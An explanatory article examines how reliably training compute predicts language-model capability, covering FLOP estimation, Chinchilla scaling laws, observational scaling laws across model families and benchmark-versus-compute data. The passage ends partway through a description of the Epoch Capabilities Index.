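# How Reliably Training Compute Predicts AI Capability Across Architectures

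## What training compute is and what it means to predict capability from it

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. It is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, has billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, the model processes text as tokens, which are short words or parts of longer ones. At each point it assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and the training program compares these with the actual next token and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. This is repeated over trillions of tokens, so the total is large. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) took about 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP, according to *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B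 (2024) took about 120 times as much.

Models with more training compute have tended to be more capable, and the amount of compute a developer plans to use is often known, or can be guessed, before the model exists. Forecasters therefore use planned compute to project what future systems will be able to do. Legislators use training compute to decide which developers have extra duties. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, points out that the EU AI Act sets a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for models that pose "systemic risks". If compute tracks capability badly, the threshold will apply to the wrong models.

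Two models can be trained with the same number of operations but have very different designs. Most language models use the Transformer, an architecture (an arrangement of the network's layers) in which each token can draw on every earlier one, but other architectures exist, and Transformers themselves vary. Estimating capability from compute means assuming that an operation adds about as much capability in one design as in another.

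### Counting the operations

Many developers do not publish their training compute, so outsiders have to estimate it. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* describes two ways to do this, one based on the model's size and the amount of training text, and the other based on the hardware.

The count from model size starts with a single token. In the forward pass, in which the model computes its prediction, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP. The backward pass then works out how to change the parameters. For each layer of the network it computes how the error depends on that layer's parameters, and also how it depends on the layer's input, so that the layer below can do the same. Each of these calculations costs about as much as the forward pass. The whole cycle therefore costs three forward passes, or 6 FLOP per parameter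 per token, and for a model with N parameters and D training tokens the training compute is

C ≈ 6ND.

A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only part of the network, so N counts only the active parameters, as in *UberWeb* (2026). Llama 3-70B, which Meta released in April 2024, is a dense model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens. The rule gives 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

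The hardware method multiplies chip-hours by the chip's peak speed and by utilisation, the share of that peak the chips reach in practice. Utilisation stays well below 100% because chips wait for data from memory and from one another, and Epoch AI's *Estimation* puts typical utilisation for large training runs at 30–50%. Meta reported 6.4 million chip-hours for Llama 3-70B, on chips with a peak of 990 trillion FLOP per second. It gave no utilisation for this model, so Epoch AI assumed 43%, slightly more than the 38–41% Meta reached on the larger 405B model. The estimate is therefore 990 × 10^12 × 6.4 million × 3,600 seconds × 0.43, or about 9.8 × 10^24 FLOP.

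Two reasonable methods thus differ by a factor of nearly 1.6 on a well-documented model. For the hardware estimate to fall to 6.3 × 10^24, the chips would have had to run at about 28% of peak, just under the usual range. The 6ND rule omits part of the computation in attention, the operation by which a token draws on earlier ones, because that part grows with the length of the text window and not with the number of parameters. The chip-hours may also include work that never went into the final model. Epoch AI uses the geometric mean, 7.9 × 10^24. For the older Llama 2-70B, the two estimates are closer, at 8.4 × 10^23 from size and 7.7 × 10^23 from hardware, and the hardware estimate is the lower one. I read these differences as a margin of error, not a bias in either direction. For the 405B model, 6ND reproduces Meta's own figure of 3.8 × 10^25.

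The margin of error is much wider for models whose developers publish little. Epoch AI sorts its estimates into confidence classes, with 90% intervals of a factor of 3, 10 or 31 either way. An estimate with every detail known except utilisation still falls in the tightest class. The figure for GPT-4, 2.1 × 10^25, is based on second-hand reports and has a 90% interval from 8.2 × 10^24 to 4.4 × 10^25, so the lower end is below the EU line. The figure for Mistral Large, 1.1 × 10^25, is based on a press report about its cost, an assumed rental price per chip-hour and an assumed utilisation of 30%; at 26% it would drop below 10^25. Errors of this size hardly matter for a trend that runs over many powers of ten, but they matter a good deal near a threshold. They also add some scatter unrelated to architecture to any plot of capability against compute.

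When little other information is available, Epoch AI estimates a model's training compute from its benchmark scores, by comparing it with models whose compute is known. It advises excluding these estimates from any analysis of how scores depend on compute, because they are already based on that relationship.

### The scaling law

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that gives a model's loss or score from its size, data or compute. Loss is the average error in predicting the next token, so lower is better. The standard version comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained over 400 models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens:

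L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is not fully predictable. A/N^α is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, and it shrinks as the model grows. B/D^β is the extra loss from limited training text. The exponents α and β set how fast each term shrinks, and A and B set its scale.

*Chinchilla Scaling*, a later refit by Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), gives E = 1.817, A = 482, α = 0.348, B = 2,085 and β = 0.366. With these constants, the formula implies that the large models of the time had too little training data for their size. Gopher, a DeepMind model, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, which gives a size penalty of 0.050, a data penalty of 0.132 and a loss of about 2.00. Hoffmann and colleagues then trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion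 tokens, using what they count as the same compute. Its penalties are 0.081 and 0.075, for a loss of about 1.97. Both models are well beyond the sizes in the fit, so these losses are extrapolations. On MMLU, an exam-style test in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%, so equal compute did not produce equal capability even with one developer and nearly the same architecture.

With a fixed budget, more parameters mean fewer tokens. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero shows that the loss is lowest when αA/N^α = βB/D^β, where shifting a little of the budget from one to the other no longer helps. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) notes that the best ratio of tokens to parameters hardly changes with the budget, since α and β are nearly equal. The ratio is about 20 tokens per parameter. With ten times the compute, both parameters and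 tokens should therefore grow about 3.2 times. OpenAI's earlier rule (Kaplan and colleagues, 2020) would have increased parameters 5.5 times and tokens only 1.8 times. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) traces much of the disagreement to training settings that did not suit the smaller models. With settings tuned for each size, the result agrees closely with that of Hoffmann and colleagues.

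If developers keep to the best balance, both penalties shrink at the same rate. With the refitted constants, the loss above E then falls roughly as C^−0.18, where 0.18 is the scaling exponent for compute. Ten times the compute removes about a third of the loss above E, and halving that loss takes nearly 50 times the compute.

The original constants were wrong. Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed 240 of the data points from the colours of dots in a published chart and found that the paper's formula fitted them poorly. The formula implied an optimal ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, although the paper's other two methods pointed to 20, the ratio used for Chinchilla. One cause was rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data penalty by about 13% at 10^11 tokens. The fitting program had also stopped too early, as one of the paper's lead authors later confirmed. The refit gives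 a ratio of about 20.

Many developers now depart from the balance on purpose. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes models trained on far more than 20 tokens per parameter as deliberately overtrained, since a smaller model costs less to run. Llama 3-70B was trained on over 200 tokens per parameter. By the refitted formula, a balanced model would reach the same loss with slightly less than 60% of the compute. This estimate is rough because the formula's constants come from Chinchilla's kind of training text, not Meta's, but the effect is as large as the gap between the two ways of counting. For its 405B model, Meta instead chose a size that *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) calls approximately compute-optimal for the budget of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, based on scaling laws Meta fitted on its own data.

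### Loss, benchmark scores and combined indices

Whether compute predicts capability also depends on how one measures capability. Loss is the easiest measure to predict because it changes smoothly, every training run produces it, and the scaling law describes it directly. But loss doesn't directly measure how well a model does the tasks people use it for, and losses from two developers are hard to compare because developers test on different text and often tokenize it differently.

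A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a score, such as the share of exam questions a model gets right. The score is closer than loss to what people want to know, but it can change nonlinearly as loss falls. Suppose a task has a ten-token answer and earns a point only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, its loss per token is −ln p and its chance of earning the point is p^10.

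| Loss per token | Chance that one token is right | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61% | 0.7% |
| 0.4 | 67% | 1.8% |
| 0.3 | 74% | 5.0% |
| 0.2 | 82% | 14% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 37% |

The loss falls in equal steps, but the first step adds about one point to the benchmark score and the last adds 23. Someone who saw only the scores might think the model had suddenly acquired a skill. Researchers call such jumps emergent abilities, and *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) lists this kind of nonlinear scoring as something that can make an ability appear emergent. It need not explain every jump. While the score is near zero, a plot of score against compute is almost no help in predicting what comes next. Once models get nearly everything right, the score stops rising however much compute they use.

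A combined index, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), summarizes a model's results on many benchmarks in one number. Because scores on benchmarks of different difficulty rise at different times, an index stays informative over a wider range of capability than any single test, and the oddities of one test affect it less. However, its unit is a convention, so a five-point gain has meaning only relative to the other models on the scale and the benchmarks included.

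### The compute-equivalent gain

A change of architecture may lower loss by 0.03 or raise an exam score by seven points, but neither figure measures how much extra compute would produce the same improvement. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. If a model trained with the improvement uses compute C, and the old method would have needed an estimated C′ to perform as well, the gain is C′/C. An improvement that lets a model match an ordinary one trained with five times the compute has a gain of 5.

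Davidson and colleagues studied additions made after the main training, such as teaching a model to use a web browser, but the ratio works just as well for a new architecture. Both methods must balance their compute optimally, or the gain will partly reflect a poor balance. The gain is also specific to a model family and a test, and can vary greatly between tests. For InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained further to follow instructions, Davidson and colleagues estimated a gain above 3,900 at following instructions, above 130 on some other language benchmarks, and no gain on many others.

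They also left open how a gain changes with scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) addressed this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by replacing the single ratio with a function f(C), defined so that the new method with compute C/f(C) matches the old method with compute C. The function is still old compute divided by new, but its value can vary with C.

As a toy example, suppose the old method's loss above the floor is E = (C/10^16)^−0.15, and let f(C) be the factor by which a new method reduces the compute C that the old method needs to reach a given loss. If one new method has the same exponent but needs a third of the compute, its gain is constant at f(C) = 3, and at equal compute its loss above the floor is always about 15% lower. Suppose another new method has no advantage at 10^16 FLOP but has an exponent of 0.20, so its loss above the floor is (C/10^16)^−0.20.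 Setting the two methods' losses equal gives f(C) = (C/10^16)^0.25, which is a scale-dependent gain.

| Compute with the old method | Same result with a constant gain of 3 | Same result with the scale-dependent gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 3.3 × 10^19 | 10^19 (f = 10) |
| 10^22 | 3.3 × 10^21 | 3.2 × 10^20 (f ≈ 32) |
| 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 10^22 (f = 100) |

Epoch AI's newsletter on software progress draws the same contrast on a graph of capability against compute, where a constant gain shifts the line sideways and a scale-dependent gain tilts it. A constant gain does little harm to prediction, because one small experiment gives the factor, and multiplying a model's compute by it gives the "effective compute" to put into the old formula. With the scale-dependent method, a researcher who measured a gain of 10 at 10^20 FLOP and applied it at 10^24 would be wrong by a factor of 10, and counting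 FLOP more carefully would not help. Both kinds of gain occur in practice. The move from Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's was scale-dependent, worth 1.75 times the compute for models the size of GPT-2 and 4 times for models the size of Google's PaLM, according to *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024).

If the new method has a higher loss floor than the old one, f(C) is undefined beyond some C, because the old method then reaches losses that the new method cannot match with any amount of compute.

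### What "compute predicts capability" can claim

People who say that compute predicts capability may mean quite different things, and evidence for one does not carry over to the others.

People who say compute predicts capability may mean that it ranks models within one family, that is, models of different sizes from one developer with one recipe. This version of the claim has the best support, and scaling laws describe this situation. Architecture and data stay fixed, and any error in the compute count tends to affect all the models alike. Epoch AI's *Estimation* accordingly treats benchmark gains as predictable from scaling laws when a developer scales up a given family.

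The claim that compute can rank models across families is much stronger, because the models differ in data, architecture, ratio of tokens to parameters and later stages of training. Epoch AI says only that scores remain correlated with compute but become less predictable from it. Its figures for GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions with four answer choices each, show how loose the correlation can be. DeepSeek-V2, a Chinese mixture-of-experts model from May 2024, got 42% right with about 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 got 33% with an estimated 2.1 × 10^25. Even at the low end of the estimate's interval, GPT-4 used eight times as much compute as DeepSeek-V2. A ranking by compute gets this pair wrong, though a single pair of models released eleven months apart proves little about the general trend.

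Or the claim may be that compute predicts the score of a model nobody has trained yet. Forecasters and developers planning a large run need this kind of prediction. The usual procedure is to train a series of small models, fit a curve and extend it. Zhao and Ren stress that the fitted exponent describes only the family and range of sizes used to fit it, and that uncertainty grows with distance from the largest pilot run. The growth is modest at first. An error of 0.02 in an exponent of 0.18, carried over a thousandfold increase in compute, changes the predicted loss above the floor by about 15%, equivalent to misjudging the compute by a factor of two. The forecaster then still has to convert loss into a score, and that relationship is nonlinear, as the ten-token example shows. If the new model also has a new architecture, the forecast needs f(C) at a scale where no one has measured it, so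 a value from small experiments will do only if the gain is constant.

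## Observational scaling laws across public model families

Few research groups can afford the series of training runs that a scaling law needs. Published models are plentiful, but a family typically has only three to five sizes, too few for a dependable curve, and models from different families differ in much more than size. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) pools 77 existing public base models (pretrained, with no instruction tuning) from 21 families and proposes one law for all of them, in which each family converts compute into capability at its own rate.

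Five models from their data show why a single curve of score against compute would fail. The training compute of these five differs by a factor of about 1.5 at most.

| Model | Developer | Training compute (FLOP) | MMLU | HellaSwag | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-66B | Meta | 7.1 × 10^22 | 27% | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 2-7B | Meta | 8.4 × 10^22 | 44% | 78% | 13% |
| StarCoder | BigCode | 9.3 × 10^22 | 32% | 47% | 34% |
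| Qwen-7B | Alibaba | 1.0 × 10^23 | 60% | 78% | 32% |
| Yi-6B | 01.AI | 1.1 × 10^23 | 64% | 77% | 16% |

HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the sensible ending for a short passage, and HumanEval tests programming. On MMLU, where random guessing scores 25%, OPT-66B barely beat chance and Yi-6B answered nearly two thirds of the questions correctly. StarCoder, which was trained on code, has the lowest HellaSwag score of the five models and the highest HumanEval score, so even the models' ranking depends on the test.

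### Reducing eight benchmarks to three numbers

Ruan and colleagues recorded each model's scores on eight standard benchmarks covering exam knowledge, common sense, school mathematics, programming, truthfulness and multilingual ability. They then applied principal component analysis (PCA), which summarizes a table of numbers using fewer variables.

Each model can be represented as a point in a space with eight axes, one per benchmark. The points form a stretched cloud. If scores on all eight benchmarks rose together at constant rates, the points would lie on a line, and a model's position along it would give all eight scores. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which the points vary most, called the first principal component, then the direction at right angles to it in which they vary most, and so on. Each component is a weighted sum of the eight scores. A component's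 share of the total variance is the share of the differences between models that it captures.

The first component explained nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three together explained about 97%. Ruan and colleagues interpret the first as general capability because all eight benchmarks contribute to it. They interpret the second as reasoning, because it emphasizes mathematics and code, and the third as programming. Earlier studies of other benchmark collections found similar results. Ruan and colleagues report that one factor explained 85% of performance on two leaderboards in Ilić (2023), and that three factors explained 82% of the variation on a third leaderboard in Burnell and colleagues (2023).

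The size of the first component depends partly on which models are included. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks in its collection (0.79 within a subject category, 0.68 across categories), but warned that models far apart in time rank similarly on almost any test, which raises such correlations. Ruan and colleagues' models range from Pythia-70M, trained with about 1.3 × 10^20 FLOP, to Llama 3-70B, trained with 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and nearly all scores rise together over so wide a range. The first component would probably be weaker among models of similar size and date.

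Ruan and colleagues plotted the first component against the logarithm of training compute for the families whose compute they could work out. Within each family the points lay close to a straight line, with R² (the share of variation the line accounts for) above 0.9. The second and third components also rose with compute, but followed it less closely. These fits are weaker evidence of a linear trend than they appear, because many families have only three or four members, and a line through three rising points often reaches an R² of 0.9 whatever the shape of the true relationship.

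### The equations and the family terms

The method has three equations. S stands for a model's capability, here a list of three numbers, one per component:

S ≈ θ_f · log C + ν_f

B_i ≈ γ_i · S

log-odds of Y ≈ β · S + α

C is training compute, B_i is the model's score on simple benchmark i, and Y is its score on a harder task the forecaster cares about. The weights γ_i come from the PCA, and β and α come from a regression. The log-odds of a score Y, ln(Y/(1 − Y)), stretches the range from 0 to 1 over the whole number line, so a straight line in log-odds is an S-shaped curve in the score.

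The subscript f marks the family and appears only in the equation that leads from compute to capability. The slope θ_f is the amount of capability the family gains with each tenfold increase in compute (using base-10 logarithms), and the intercept ν_f shifts the whole line up or down. Differences in recipe between families enter the law only through these two terms. The other two equations are the same for every family, so Ruan and colleagues assume that two models with the same S will do equally well on the harder task, regardless of who built them or how much compute each used.

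Two invented families show what follows from this. Let S be a single number, and suppose that

- family A has θ = 1.0 and ν = −22;
- family B has θ = 0.6 and ν = −12.2;
- a simple exam gives a score of 40% plus 15 points for each unit of S;
- the log-odds of success on a hard task are 1.5 S − 2.

| Compute (FLOP) | A: capability | A: exam | A: hard task | B: capability | B: exam | B: hard task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
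| 10^22 | 0.0 | 40% | 12% | 1.0 | 55% | 38% |
| 10^23 | 1.0 | 55% | 38% | 1.6 | 64% | 60% |
| 10^24 | 2.0 | 70% | 73% | 2.2 | 73% | 79% |

A forecaster who has studied only family A will predict that a family B model trained with 10^22 FLOP scores 12% on the hard task, but it scores 38%. If the forecaster instead gives the model the simple exam, it scores 55%, which corresponds to S = 1.0 and therefore to 38% on the hard task. This second prediction is correct and does not require knowing the model's compute.

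The simple exam requires a finished model, though. Predicting an untrained B model requires θ and ν for family B, which take at least two smaller B models of known compute to estimate. Someone who tested only the B model at 10^22 and borrowed A's slope would expect S = 3.0 and a hard-task score of 92% at 10^24, but the true score is 79%. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) describes a later extension of the method that predicts across families, also on the condition that smaller models from the same family are available.

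The family terms also translate into compute-equivalent gains. Family A would need 10^23 FLOP to match B's model at 10^22, so B's gain over A is 10 at that point. The gain falls to 4 at 10^23 and 1.6 at 10^24 because A has the steeper slope. If the slopes were equal, the gain would be constant. Ruan and colleagues use the same conversion to put all their models on one axis. For each model, they calculate how much compute a Llama 2 model would have needed to match it on a given task, and call this its Llama-2-equivalent FLOP.

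### Hold-out tests

A regression with several free weights can fit past data well and still predict badly, so Ruan and colleagues fitted their curves on weaker models and tested them on stronger ones. By default, they split the models at the training compute of Llama 2-7B, 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP, fitting on the 47 models at or below it and testing on the 30 above it. They measured error as the mean squared difference between predicted and actual scores on the test models, and compared it with the error when predicting from training compute or parameter count.

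Ruan and colleagues began with tasks that earlier researchers had labelled emergent. The main test used four: unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian, subtracting three-digit numbers and multiplying two-digit numbers. For the two arithmetic tasks, they cut the compute limit to a quarter of its usual value because many models under the usual limit already scored almost perfectly. They also removed the school-mathematics benchmark GSM8K from the inputs for these two tasks. On all four tasks, the three components gave a much lower error than training compute did. When the researchers varied the dividing line so that the test set held anywhere from 60% to 5% of the models, the components had clearly lower overall error in 7 of 8 set-ups. On one further task, transcribing words into phonetic script, the predicted curve missed the actual trend.

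Their fitted curve for unscrambling words has log-odds of 2.00 × log10(C) − 6.11, where C is the Llama-2-equivalent compute, apparently in units of 10^21 FLOP as in their table of models. The curve gives about 1% at 8.4 × 10^21 FLOP, 9% at 8.4 × 10^22, 44% at 8.4 × 10^23 and 85% at 8.4 × 10^24. If only three or four models were plotted, this smooth curve would look like a jump, as in the ten-token example.

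For agent tasks, in which a model takes many steps in a simulated environment, Ruan and colleagues used instruction-tuned models, including OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2. They could not predict those two models' performance from compute because the developers had not published it. They held out the top 10% of models on each of two agent benchmarks (GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench, GPT-4 on AgentBoard) and fitted the curve on models that scored more than 10% lower. The predictions for the held-out models were close. Programming skill, measured by HumanEval, had a large weight on both benchmarks. But these test sets were tiny, with models from only one or two developers, and when Ruan and colleagues instead held out a fifth of the AgentBench models, the curve somewhat underestimated the stronger ones.

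Ruan and colleagues also tested chain-of-thought prompting, in which worked examples lead a model to write out its reasoning before answering. They used GSM8K, again removed from the inputs, and fitted one curve for plain prompting and another for chain-of-thought on the weaker models. Both curves predicted the stronger models' scores well, and more reliably than compute or model size did. By the published formulas, chain-of-thought raises the score from about 6% to 17% for a model equivalent to Llama 2-7B, and from about 17% to 61% for one equivalent to Llama 2-70B. The benefit grows with capability, and small models were enough to reveal this. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, training compute alone already predicted the average score reasonably well. Ruan and colleagues suggest that averaging over many tasks cancels the noise in each.

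Ruan and colleagues published their fitted formulas in May 2024. Their strictest check came that September, when they tested the formulas on 20 models from 8 families released after publication. The curves for the emergent tasks remained accurate, even for Llama 3.1-405B, which is far larger than any model used to fit them. The curves for plain prompting on GSM8K were somewhat inaccurate.

### What the method leaves open

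These tests support the two equations that have no family subscript, showing that scores on simple benchmarks predict scores on harder tasks across families. Ruan and colleagues revised their paper in July 2024 to stress that their predictions come from benchmark scores, not training FLOP. Compute predicts capability only within a family, and not always there. When Ruan and colleagues fitted compute curves to single families, accurate extrapolation typically took at least five models, and the curves for Qwen1.5 and OPT each predicted one task well and another poorly.

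The evidence on architecture is limited. Nearly all of the original 77 models are dense Transformers. They included the mixture-of-experts model Mixtral, but it had no compute figure, so it was left out of the fits of capability against compute. The later test set included DeepSeek-V2, also a mixture-of-experts model, and Jamba, a hybrid. The predictions held on this wider set, which is encouraging for predicting harder benchmarks from simpler ones. However, a few models with unusual architectures cannot show whether a given architecture changes the slope θ_f or only the intercept ν_f. The models also differ in data, and the method cannot separate the effect of data from that of architecture.

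All the compute figures come from the 6ND rule and share its errors. The rule also omits compute spent on making training data, which is probably why Microsoft's Phi models, trained partly on text written by other models, appear in the plots as far more capable than their compute suggests. Ruan and colleagues add that they did not allow for contamination, where benchmark questions leak into the training text, or for differences in training recipe within a family. Every model in the study dates from before September 2024, so reasoning models are absent.

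### Later tests on larger sets of models

Kearns (2026), in the Oxford master's thesis *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tested Ruan and colleagues' observational method on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, using public leaderboard results. He hid one subtask at a time, extracted components from the other 18, fitted the hidden subtask on the lowest 80% of scores and predicted the top 20%. The average squared error, on a log-odds scale, was 1.47 for the observational method and 3.56 for a curve based on parameter count alone, and the method beat parameter count on all 19 subtasks. Kearns's own model, which treats size and capability as separate quantities, had an error of 1.16, but its improvement over Ruan and colleagues' method was not statistically significant.

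Kearns questions what the first component means. It always explained at least 73% of the variance, and in a typical run it followed the logarithm of parameter count more closely than any other component did, with an R² of 0.53. Kearns concludes that it is largely a stand-in for model size and not a capability in its own right. This is mixed evidence that compute predicts capability. A quantity related to scale accounts for most of the differences between models, but size leaves almost half of the variation in that quantity unexplained.

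*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimates the best score that developers reach from a given amount of pretraining compute, after all the later stages of training, rather than predicting each model's score. The data cover about 5,000 existing results and over 2,000 new evaluations of open models from 2022 to 2026, on six benchmarks. For each benchmark, the paper fits an S-shaped curve of score against the logarithm of compute, placed so that 98% of models at any level of compute should fall below it. At 10^24 FLOP, the curves are at 83% on IFEval (a test of following instructions), 54% on the hardest level of the MATH benchmark and 42% on GPQA.

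To test whether such curves hold over time, Zhang and colleagues divided the leaderboard models into four periods up to March 2025, fitted the curve on one period and applied it to the next. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models under the curve stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. The main exception was mathematics, where newer models kept scoring above the old curve. The S-curve missed the intended share by 2.2 points on average, against 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute, so accounting for compute helped only modestly. Zhang and colleagues also tested new models only within the range of compute that the earlier period had covered, so the result is only weak evidence about larger models.

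Zhang and colleagues also compared base and post-trained models. Among base models from different families, those trained with more compute often scored lower than those trained with less. The top scores among post-trained models rose far more consistently with compute. Zhang and colleagues take this to mean that compute predicts a model's potential better than its raw score. This can help a developer plan a budget, but an outsider who knows only a model's compute can estimate roughly how good it could become, and its actual performance may be much lower. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the PCA, the top three components again explained most of the variance (about 95%), but only the first rose clearly with compute across families. Ruan and colleagues had found that the other two also rose within families.

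### When scores do not follow a curve at all

Ruan and colleagues chose tasks on which at least some models did well, and most of those tasks followed a smooth curve. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had predicted task scores from pretraining loss, and found a close fit to the expected line for only 18 (39%). On the other 28, scores either fell as models improved, rose and then fell, jumped abruptly, scattered widely or showed no trend.

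Small changes in setup also altered the pattern. On CommonsenseQA, a question-answering test, one research group's models first improved and then got worse, while another group's followed a clean curve. The groups differed in details such as the number of answer choices. On a reading-comprehension test, changing the text used to measure loss reversed which of two training datasets looked better. Lourie and colleagues conclude that researchers must check for a regular trend on each task before relying on one. Their result applies to single tasks and to loss as the predictor, so it does not contradict the stable first component, which averages over many tests. But it is a reason not to assume that any new task will follow the third of Ruan and colleagues' equations.

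Other results show compute predicting benchmark scores well under narrow conditions. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) compared curves that predict score directly from compute with two-stage predictions, which estimate loss from compute and then score from loss. When both were fitted on smaller runs and tested on larger ones, the direct curves kept errors low across a wide range of cutoffs for the fitting data, while the two-stage predictions had higher errors that depended more on the cutoff. These were controlled training runs, without the mix of model families in Ruan and colleagues' data.

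*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a review, reports that Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2025) found that pretraining loss corresponded to capability even when the scale, architecture and tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) changed, as long as the training data stayed the same. If that holds generally, an architecture that lowers loss on fixed data should raise benchmark scores by about as much as any other change that reaches the same loss, and much of the difference in capability between model families at equal loss would come from their data. A 2023 study by Liu and colleagues, cited in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026), is evidence against a strict version of this, because models with nearly identical loss differed substantially on later tasks.

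## Benchmark scores plotted against training compute, and how the relation moves over time

Ruan and colleagues fitted a separate line for each model family. Epoch AI took a simpler approach, plotting benchmark scores against estimated training compute for models from many developers on one chart. On GPQA Diamond, where guessing scores 25%, most models trained with less than 10^24 FLOP do little better than chance, and some do worse because they fail to follow the question format. Above 10^24 FLOP, Epoch AI reports that accuracy rises by about 12 percentage points with every tenfold increase in compute. On MATH Level 5, the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark, the rise is about 17 points, but the trend is much noisier.

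The chart's data table covers only models released between June 2023 and October 2024. Nine of them show how widely scores vary at similar levels of compute.

| Model | Developer | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3-8B | Meta | April 2024 | 7.2 × 10^23 | 30% |
| Yi-1.5-34B | 01.AI | May 2024 | 7.3 × 10^23 | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | DeepSeek | May 2024 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 42% |
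| Qwen1.5-72B | Alibaba | February 2024 | 1.3 × 10^24 | 29% |
| Llama 3-70B | Meta | April 2024 | 7.9 × 10^24 | 38% |
| Llama 3.1-70B | Meta | July 2024 | 7.9 × 10^24 | 45% |
| Nemotron-4 340B | Nvidia | June 2024 | 1.8 × 10^25 | 42% |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | June 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 33% |
| Llama 3.1-405B | Meta | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 51% |

At 12 points per tenfold increase in training compute, GPT-4 should score about 16 points above DeepSeek-V2, but it scores 9 points below. The two 70-billion-parameter Llama models have the same developer and compute estimate, but their scores differ by 7 points. Most scores in the table have a standard deviation of 2 to 4 points, so some of these differences are test noise, but that noise is too small to explain the gap between GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V2.

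The slope depends heavily on which models are included. Only 20 of the 48 entries for GPQA Diamond have a compute estimate. A least-squares line through all 20 rises by about 11 points per tenfold increase in compute, close to Epoch AI's figure. A line through the 14 models trained with at least 10^24 FLOP rises by only about 4 points, and without Llama 3.1-405B it is almost flat. In this sample, most of the rise comes from the gap between a group of models scoring near or below chance and all the larger models. Epoch AI's published trend also includes later models, such as DeepSeek-R1 from early 2025, so it need not match a line fitted to the older table.

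Scores on MATH Level 5 vary even more. Llama 3-70B solved 22% and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B solved 58%, although their estimated training compute is nearly equal (7.9 and 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP) and Meta released its model only five months earlier. On Epoch AI's trend, a 36-point gap corresponds to more than a hundredfold difference in compute.

### What the missing estimates do to the fit

The 28 entries without a compute estimate include the five best scorers on GPQA Diamond: OpenAI's o1-preview (70%) and o1-mini (61%), two versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (58% and 56%) and the September 2024 version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro (58%). The best model with an estimate, Llama 3.1-405B, scored 51%. Of the 20 models with estimates, 17 have open weights (the developer published the trained parameters). The fitted line therefore mostly describes open models and leaves out the strongest models of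 the period.

Nobody outside the companies knows which way the missing models would move the line. The higher-scoring version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet is 7 points above the open model Llama 3.1-405B. If Anthropic trained it with the same compute as Llama, the gap would be evidence of a better recipe. If Anthropic used about four times as much, or 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, the two models would lie on a single line with a slope of 12 points per tenfold increase in compute, and compute alone would explain the gap.

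The sample also has few models at the low end of training compute. In the discussion under Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a team member guessed that developers of closed models pay much less attention to models below about 10^25 FLOP, and said that Epoch AI prioritizes testing frontier models. The sample therefore rarely includes both small and large models from the same closed family, which are needed to measure a slope.

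Errors in existing compute estimates have a more predictable effect than missing estimates. If analysts overestimate training compute for some models and underestimate it for others, the points spread out horizontally but not vertically, and the fitted line is flatter than the true one.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index is built

The Epoch Capabilities Index covers a wider range of capability than GPQA Diamond. By mid-2026 it combined 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the statistical model behind it:

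score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b))

C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b sets how sharply its scores rise with capability. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. When a model's capability equals a benchmark's difficulty, the predicted score is 50%.

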